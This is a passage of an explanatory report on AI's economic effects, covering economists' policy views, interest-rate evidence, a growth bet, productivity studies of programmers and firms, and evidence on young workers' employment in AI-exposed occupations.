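The expectation of continuity seems to have lasted. The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the survey's authors work, later found that about 80% of each group it asked expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

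### Which policies economists support

The survey also described six policies and asked about their effects. The table covers the three on which opinion is easiest to compare.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Economists' forecast for participation in 2030, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% | +1 point |
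| Universal basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| Job guarantee: a federal job at $15 an hour or more for anyone who wants one | 13.7% | 57.1% | +2 points |

Economists thought the job guarantee would do most to keep people in the labour force, but few of them wanted it. Their objections must therefore be to something other than its effect on participation, such as its cost or the usefulness of the jobs. The public made similar growth forecasts but was four times as likely to support the guarantee, so better forecasts would probably not end the disagreement.

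Karger and colleagues asked for opinions without specifying a scenario, so the results are a weaker guide to what economists would want in a crisis. A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP. This looks extravagant if unemployment stays near 5%, but it is less than the $3.9 trillion needed to compensate knowledge workers in the extreme Anthropic scenario. Several economists also doubted that retraining, the most popular policy, could keep up with automation if progress were rapid, so it may suit mild disruption best.

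### What interest rates imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, J. Zachary Mazlish and Basil Halperin, who also co-wrote the survey, applies this idea to interest rates. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. If either belief became common, people would save less and borrow more, which would raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

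In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction.

If impatience is 1%, aversion is one and there is no risk of extinction, 2% growth gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and 30% growth gives about 31%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that countries with higher expected growth tend to have higher long-term real rates. When they first published the argument in January 2023, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was below 2%, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within those 30 years.

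The strength of this evidence depends on the belief one wants to test. The table uses the same impatience and aversion, and assumes that growth will be 2% for ten years and that AI may then raise it to 30% for the next twenty.

| Investors' probability of the boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

If explosive growth comes, people will be about 230 times richer after 30 years, and being repaid for a 30-year bond will matter very little to them. A 10% chance of this lowers the price they would pay for the bond by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points a year. A 10% chance of extinction has almost the same effect. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but weak evidence against a probability of 10% or 15%, because the effect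 would be too small to separate from everything else that moves rates.

Recent borrowing costs support the same conclusion. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reports mortgage rates near 7% and forecasts of 2.4% to 2.7% for core inflation in late 2027. The real mortgage rate is therefore about 4.5%, far below 21%, and the US government borrows at lower rates than homebuyers do.

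Critics have several replies. Workers who expect AI to take their wages have a reason to save more, which would push rates down. New products, such as a treatment that added twenty healthy years of life, could also give people who are already rich a reason to save a great deal. And investors who believe in explosive growth may be too few to move the bond market. Betting against long-term bonds can lose money for years before other investors come to agree, so even a correct belief may not affect prices quickly.

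The first reply seems the most serious, because models of full automation often predict that wages fall while output rises sharply. It weakens the inference that low rates point to ordinary growth, but only if the people who fear for their wages have enough money to affect rates.

A rise in rates would be ambiguous too. Companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up whether or not the investment pays off. Most of the bank economists in the Business Times article expect persistent inflation to lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times within four months.

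### Bank forecasts for 2027

The same economists, at JPMorgan, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and other firms, expect the US economy to grow by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, after 2.6% in 2026. They expect AI investment to keep rising, but more slowly. They worry most about a fall in AI share prices, which would make data centres harder to finance and reduce spending by wealthy households. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, David Mericle, does not expect AI to start displacing workers faster until at least 2028.

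These forecasts cannot show which of the longer-term projections is more likely, because they mainly cover the effect of building data centres, while the projections cover what AI will do once it is running. Even the extreme Anthropic scenario differs little from the modest one before the end of 2027.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, five people bet on the disagreement. Under the original terms, given in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the outcome depends on whether US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

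| Side | Stakes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Growth reaches 15% | William MacAskill $10,000, Samuel Albanie $25,000, Tom Cohen $25,000 | $60,000 |
| It does not | Benjamin Moll $40,000, Andrew Ho $200,000 | $240,000 |

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints the same terms. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives different stakes for Moll, $80,000 against $20,000, but the same four-to-one odds. It also names Dwarkesh Patel and Robin Hanson as supporters of opposite sides.

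At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side if the chance of 15% growth is above 20%, and the other side if it is below. The 20% is not the bettors' shared estimate, since they bet because they disagreed. MacAskill's side may need a probability well above 20% for the bet to be worthwhile, because its winnings would arrive when money is more plentiful and it could not collect if AI caused a catastrophe.

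The threshold is high, but GDP growth in the extreme Anthropic scenario, 16.6% in the last year before 2030, would just meet it after subtracting population growth. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, with a higher threshold and a later deadline. Barnett wins if world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043.

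The energy condition is a sensible addition, because GDP may be a poor measure of a very different economy. Trammell, who also co-wrote the survey, argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries today, or one country over time, but a weak one when comparing possible futures with different technologies. People might often be better off in a future where GDP grew more slowly than in one where it grew faster. If Trammell is right, MacAskill's side could lose the bet even if AI had changed people's lives enormously.

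## Productivity gains from AI so far

People have now used AI at work for several years, and researchers have begun to measure the results. AI speeds up many individual tasks considerably, but the gains are smaller for finished products, and smaller still for firms and the national economy. The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where people adopted AI early and software records nearly every step of the work.

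Most studies of single tasks find that AI raises productivity by 15% to 50%, according to a review by Fruits and Stout (2026), *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, cited in Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Most of those studies tested chatbots or autocomplete tools that suggest code as a programmer types. Newer tools, called agents, can write and test whole programs, and their effects are harder to measure.

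### Trials with programmers

In the first half of 2025, METR tested AI tools on 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when they could (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

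METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers needed 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these numbers unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and other developers refused to take part. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks it probably understates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some developers did other work while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. Refusing paid work without AI shows how much developers like the tools, but given the results of the first trial, it is weak evidence that the tools make them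 faster.

In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave much higher figures. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might spend minutes making an interactive chart that would once have taken days, but that adds little to the project.

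Even the value figures are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use.

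Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its goal. Estimates of how much of the rise came from AI depend on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 72% |
| The same, after removing changes that affected the whole company in a given month | 46% |
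| The same, averaged over all months of use | 22% |
| Adopters with colleagues who had not yet started | 14% or 18%, neither clearly different from zero |

He and colleagues prefer an estimate of 46%. They think the lowest estimates attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI, because AI's effect grows as developers gain experience. That is plausible, but the effect of experience is hard to separate from the effect of better models, and developers who already produce more also use AI more. The evidence that AI raised output at this company is fairly strong, but the size of the effect could be anywhere from under 20% to about 70%.

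The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. With more code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The company did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, though that measure would miss many defects.

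At one company, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which is still small next to a programmer's salary. The researchers regard the company as an unusually favourable case. Even there, starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but by only about 12% in parts created before 2022. Many large firms depend on old code, so they may gain less.

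### From code to finished software

A pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing and managing code, through to the release of finished software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

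| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of work because AI can use more code than necessary for the same result. But the gain also falls from 180% for commits to 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this drop to weak links in the process. People still have to review changes, combine them and decide what to publish, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

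The estimated elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks in the whole economy. Suppose writing code makes up half the cost of a release. With an elasticity of 0.25, free, unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only 26% if the other half of the work stayed the same. This is some of the best direct evidence for the weak-links argument, but it comes from one industry, and the estimate will change if AI takes over more of the later steps.

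Customers may not want the extra software either. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that firms write for themselves, so they could miss some of the benefit.

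Other data suggest problems after the code is written. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, CircleCI analysed 28 million automated runs that build and test software. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of the program fell by 7%. The share of successful builds fell to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. O'Reilly also describes a Harvard experiment in which 78 people used AI for work outside their expertise. AI helped everyone equally to come up with ideas, but those furthest from the field did 13% worse than experts at carrying out the work.

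### What firms report

The Census Bureau regularly asks US firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Keynes notes in *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* that fewer than 20% said yes towards the end of 2025. About a quarter did by December 2026. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones.

Surveys of executives find much wider adoption. Yotzov and colleagues asked more than 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their companies used AI. But Klement's *High hopes* reports that use averaged 1.5 hours a week, and that only 7% reported more than five hours. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), cites this survey and another, from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), as evidence that use remains shallow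 even where many firms have adopted AI.

The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years, which is close to Acemoglu's projected pace. The gain would be about 1.1% if everyone used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and it made those hours 30% more productive, so much of the time saved on individual tasks may not show up in firms' results. The executives expected a further 1.4% gain over the next three years. In a separate survey, US employees estimated the past gain at 0.5% and expected a further 0.9%.

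Effects on profit are also hard to find. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, only 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. But AI can raise productivity without raising profit. If every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings to customers through lower prices.

Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses of AI but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, according to *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Keynes also mentions a Goldman Sachs compilation of companies' own reports, in which the average gain was 32%, and compares such reports to parents boasting at the playground. That average may overstate the typical gain, because companies that gained nothing have little reason to announce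 it.

Jason Furman, an economist who once advised President Obama, divides firms into three groups, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). Most have not yet used AI on a large scale. Some have become less productive because they employ people to work out how to use it. Perhaps 10% have achieved large gains, though this figure is Furman's impression and not a count. The average gain could therefore be near zero even if a few firms have gained a lot.

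### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not its computers turn out to be useful. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* reports that different economists attributed 92%, 39% or almost none of US growth in 2025 to investment in AI.

The main reason is imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when a US company buys a $100 server that cost $75 to import, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $75, and GDP rises by $25. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023.

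In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the economy would look like without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The model's estimate of the total effect is also about 0.3%, because the extra demand raised interest rates, which reduced other investment. Including the extra spending by shareholders made richer by the boom in AI shares raises the estimate to 0.6%.

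Furman's estimate of the total since mid-2024 comes to a little under 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, or about a tenth of US growth. Economists quoted by Fortune (2026) put the combined effect of investment and share prices at a third of growth towards the end of 2025. Furman's estimate seems more useful for the whole period because it allows for imports and interest rates and does not depend on a few unusual months, though he notes that it comes from a single model.

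Furman estimates that if the AI investment boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the following year. Neither the current boom nor such a slowdown is much evidence about how useful AI is. His estimate excludes any gains from using AI, and he describes the signs of those gains so far as "debatable and not large".

### National productivity

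US productivity has grown faster since the pandemic than before it. The figures below cover nonfarm businesses and include later revisions, so they are not comparable with the lower figures given earlier for 2024 and 2025.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

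The two annual figures come from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* and the others from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and such figures fluctuate a lot.

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. The timing supports this conclusion, since productivity growth sped up around three years before ChatGPT and then slowed between 2024 and 2026, while more firms were adopting AI.

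Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist behind several of the studies discussed earlier, disagrees. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he argued in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise US productivity. New data showed that the economy had added 403,000 fewer jobs than first thought, while output kept growing quickly. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, almost double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The official figure is now 2.3%, which weakens his case but is still well above that average. The Decoder notes that he co-founded a company that helps businesses introduce AI. Imas changed his mind in March 2026 and, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, now also sees signs of AI in the national data.

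The Decoder objects that the growth could come from spending on data centres rather than the use of AI, but Furman's estimates suggest that this spending explains at most a small part of it. In his simulation, investment and share prices raise GDP by 0.6% and lower unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If employment rose by about as much as unemployment fell, output per worker rose by only about 0.3% over more than two years.

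There are better explanations than AI for the recent productivity growth. Joe Brusuelas of the consulting firm RSM credits machinery and software that companies bought during the pandemic's labour shortages, according to Market Realist's *Trump believes AI can recreate the 1990s economic boom* (2026). Keynes suggests that uncertainty about tariffs made firms slow to hire, so existing staff produced more. Firms can also raise output for a while by working their machines and staff harder. The San Francisco Fed publishes a productivity measure that removes this effect, and Delo's *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* reports that it rose by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, likewise told Yicai that total factor productivity (TFP) did not account for the growth of 2024 and 2025.

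Comparing industries is more informative than one national figure, because AI should have its largest effects where people use it most. Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed compared the time workers in each industry said AI saved them with the change in that industry's productivity growth from 2015–2019 to the period since ChatGPT's release. Keynes reports that industries with larger time savings also had unusually fast productivity growth.

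Soto and colleagues group industries by exposure to AI and find faster growth in the most exposed group. But the differences between groups have been fairly stable for years, which suggests that AI did not cause them. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI spread. The industry evidence therefore suggests that AI has had some effect on productivity, but does not establish how large it is.

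Furman told Yicai that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. This is a judgement, but it is close to what executives and employees report. The inputs that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply a similar figure. If people used AI for 1.4% of all work, and each use brought the gain in their modest scenario, TFP would be about 0.25% higher. These estimates are rough, but none supports a gain of several per cent.

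### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson attributes the small gains so far to a delay that he, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Because official statistics record investment in training and reorganisation poorly, measured productivity dips before it rises, following the shape of a J. The New York Fed (2026) adds that the costs can show up early as higher prices, as they already have for memory chips and consumer electronics.

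Suppose a firm has 100 employees and sells $20 million of services a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, so sales fall to $19 million and measured productivity falls by 5%. The five employees have produced something valuable, but the statistics don't count it. If the redesign later allows all 100 to produce 10% more than before, sales rise to $22 million. Measured productivity then rises 16% from its low point, although the firm is only 10% more productive than it was at the start. Official figures therefore understate progress during the redesign and overstate it afterward.

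Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is moving from the investment phase into what he calls the harvest phase. Martin Baily, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Associated Press that companies don't change that fast, because change is expensive and risky and because managers may not understand the technology.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, output did not fall at first. By one of their less conservative methods, the gain in output grew from about 51% after three months of use to 99% after nine. Learning took months there rather than decades, but it probably takes longer in firms whose work is harder to change than programming.

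The J-curve can become an excuse because it is consistent with both weak growth during the investment phase and strong growth once the investment pays off. National productivity alone therefore cannot test it. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether exposed industries outperform the rest and whether investment leads to productivity gains. The table adds some comparisons that the studies above allow.

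| What to measure | If large gains are on their way | If the effect is small |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that adopted AI early and use it heavily | Their lead over similar firms grows each year | Their lead stays small or stops growing |
| Spending on training and reorganisation | High now, followed by faster growth in the same firms | High now, with no later gain |
| Industries most exposed to AI | Growth rises above their own earlier trend | The old differences between industries continue |
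| Software releases and their use | They catch up with the growth in code | They remain far behind |

If firms are spending little on reorganisation, the J-curve may not explain their small productivity gains. Most firms may instead have gained little because they have barely started using AI, in which case larger gains could not begin until they used it more. Current surveys of AI use fit this explanation at least as well as they fit a phase of hidden investment.

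It will take years of national data to tell the smaller projections apart. Annual productivity growth fell by almost a full percentage point between 2024 and 2025, so nobody could detect an extra 0.1 points a year. The 1.4% gain that executives expect over three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year, would also be hard to see outside the industries most exposed to AI. An extra 1.5 points a year should become visible within several years, and the double-digit growth in the most extreme scenarios would be obvious within a year.

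## Effects on jobs so far

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier and far below the 10–20% Amodei warned of. The rate has fallen partly because the workforce has shrunk. In November, employers cut 6,000 jobs and 178,000 people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month this year, compared with 166,000 in 2023 and 2024.

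Such weak job growth would once have pushed unemployment up, but the country now needs fewer new jobs because more people are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026) reports that economists estimate at most 40,000 new jobs a month are needed to keep unemployment steady, down from over 150,000 in 2024. Firms are also laying off few people, and new claims for unemployment benefits recently fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years. Young people, however, are struggling to find a first job. If AI is already affecting employment, the effect is therefore more likely to appear in hiring than in the unemployment rate.

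### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026) puts all US layoffs in October at 1.6 million, so the cuts attributed to AI are about 0.3% of the usual monthly total.

The count could be too high. A company that hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI because that sounds better to investors, and some announced cuts may never happen. The count could also be too low. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) points out that it leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms don't refill when someone leaves.

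Companies' explanations for job cuts also change too quickly to reflect AI's actual effect on jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that keeps its own count, recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026. The number fell 97% to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November.

A survey with a comparison group is more informative. In December 2026 the OECD published a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, which Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) summarises. Over the previous year, 11% of firms that use AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms that don't, and 39% of AI users had added staff. Of the AI users that cut staff, 9% (about 1% of all AI users) said AI had played an important part. However, growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide some job losses.

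Goldman Sachs' model suggests that AI's net effect in June was to reduce employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs ocenił, że zatrudnienie przy centrach danych przekroczyło trend* (2026). The losses are concentrated in a few occupations. For example, employment in US call centres is 39% below its earlier trend. Employment in construction connected with data centres is 319,000 above its trend. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this gain would not give AI's overall effect on jobs, because the two figures cover different periods and the construction jobs end when the buildings are finished.

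### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI affects employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its monthly records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, at firms that were in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They used task ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Software development and customer service are among the most exposed occupations, and construction is among the least.

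The first version of the study, from August 2025, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. The August 2026 version gives a gap of 19%. Since November 2022, employment of this age group has fallen by 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by 10% in the other three, so it is 19% lower in the exposed occupations than if it had also grown by 10% there (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

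The gap has widened by less than the difference between these headline figures. The 13% came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting everyone at a firm, while the 19% is a direct comparison. The same direct comparison gave 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment in the most exposed group of occupations has grown by 4%. The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people, rather than from young workers becoming more likely to leave or lose exposed jobs.

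Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand tasks over to AI, but it did not fall in the same way where they mainly use AI as an assistant. This comparison uses Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude by whether users hand a task over to the AI or work on it together. The pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved in the decline, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

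The 19% figure probably does not apply to the whole country, because ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP data but 2 in the government's American Community Survey, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey, which may explain part of the difference.

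Administrative records support the direction of the finding. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. But hiring fell immediately, before most firms could have put the technology to much use. Either employers cut back because they expected AI to do the work, or something else that happened at about the same time caused the drop.

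Job postings show a similar decline. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. By early 2025, postings had fallen by about 8% for each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. They estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. Postings measure demand for workers more directly than employment does, but a firm can advertise a job without filling it, and many manual jobs are never advertised online.

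### Studies that find little or no effect

If AI is replacing young workers, firms that adopt it should hire fewer of them than similar firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark, where firms can hire and fire about as easily as in the United States. They surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

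Chatbot users' earnings and hours changed no differently from non-users', and the estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. Early-career employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI, as it did in the United States, but it did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI.

According to this test, adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the decline in early-career workers' share of employment. That share was about 8% in these occupations and fell by about 0.6 percentage points. At the 43% of workplaces that encouraged AI use, the estimates rule out an extra fall of more than 0.33 points. An extra fall of that size would lower the overall share by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points.

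Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not cannot detect an effect that reaches both. Non-adopters may also stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer of them. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, which also blurs the comparison. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey covered only people with jobs, so it left out those whom firms never hired. The data also end before AI agents became common.

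The Texas study is consistent with employers cutting back on hiring in anticipation of AI. Existing firms with more exposed jobs had reduced their job postings by 8–9% by early 2026. But Dodini and Smith measured exposure by the jobs each firm used to advertise, not by whether it used AI.

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab compared how quickly the mix of US occupations has shifted since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it shifted when computers and the internet arrived (Workplace Insight, *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*). The mix is changing slightly faster than before, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports that the acceleration began before AI was widely used.

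This method would detect mass displacement, but it would easily miss a problem confined to young workers. In the ADP data, people aged 22 to 25 held less than a tenth of all jobs, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed occupation groups. An 11% fall in employment among young workers in those two groups is less than 0.7% of total employment. The Yale result is therefore compatible with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also find no widespread job losses.

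### Why wages have not fallen

Davis found in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* that employment in the tenth of US industries most exposed to AI has fallen by 1% since late 2022, while total employment has grown by about 2.5%. Yet average weekly wages in those industries rose by 8.5%, compared with 7.5% nationally. If AI were only replacing workers, wages should have fallen too.

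Davis suggests that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff. He compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in each of 205 occupations. Experienced workers typically earn 40% more, but the gap is more than 100% for lawyers and less than 10% for fast-food cooks. He estimates that each standard deviation increase in AI exposure lowers annual wage growth by about 0.3 percentage points in occupations where experience earns nothing extra, and raises it by about 0.2 points where experience is most valuable.

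Average wages can also rise when firms employ fewer lower-paid workers. Suppose a firm has 80 senior employees earning $120,000 and 20 juniors earning $60,000. If it cuts the number of juniors to ten, the average salary rises by almost 5%, although nobody has received a raise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduce this problem by following people who stayed at the same firm. At all ages, their inflation-adjusted base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. These results are better evidence than industry averages, but they exclude bonuses and shares, which are an important part of pay in many exposed occupations. Firms also rarely cut salaries quickly, so stable pay does not rule out a fall in demand for workers.

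### Other possible causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Many technology firms also cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their estimates for several such alternative explanations. The table compares young workers in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, at firms with records since 2018.

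| Adjustment | Employment gap since November 2022, in percentage points | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | −15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | ±10 |
| All three | −8 | ±11 |

Interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, since many of the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the decline in young workers' employment.

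Over-hiring by technology companies cannot be the main cause either. Only about 10% of young graduates work in the industry, according to EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026), and the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations. The same evidence makes it less likely that the cause was a 2022 tax change that stopped US firms from immediately deducting the full cost of software development.

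However, the pandemic boom went beyond technology. Young people's employment in exposed occupations rose by 13 percentage points relative to other occupations by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The fall had nearly reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Relative employment went on to fall about 17 points below its level before the boom, but whatever caused the earlier fall may have continued after the release.

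Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder is no longer clearly different from zero. Graduates may have had a harder time for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. They also find a gap between more and less exposed occupations among those where few workers have degrees, so graduates' troubles cannot explain all of it.

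Lower immigration helps explain weak job growth overall, but not why occupations exposed to AI have done worse than others. It probably reduces the supply of workers most in construction, restaurants and other work with little exposure to AI, which would narrow the gap.

AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but other causes may account for half or more of the gap. The evidence does not yet support a wider effect. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar view and expect most of the labour market's adjustment to come later.

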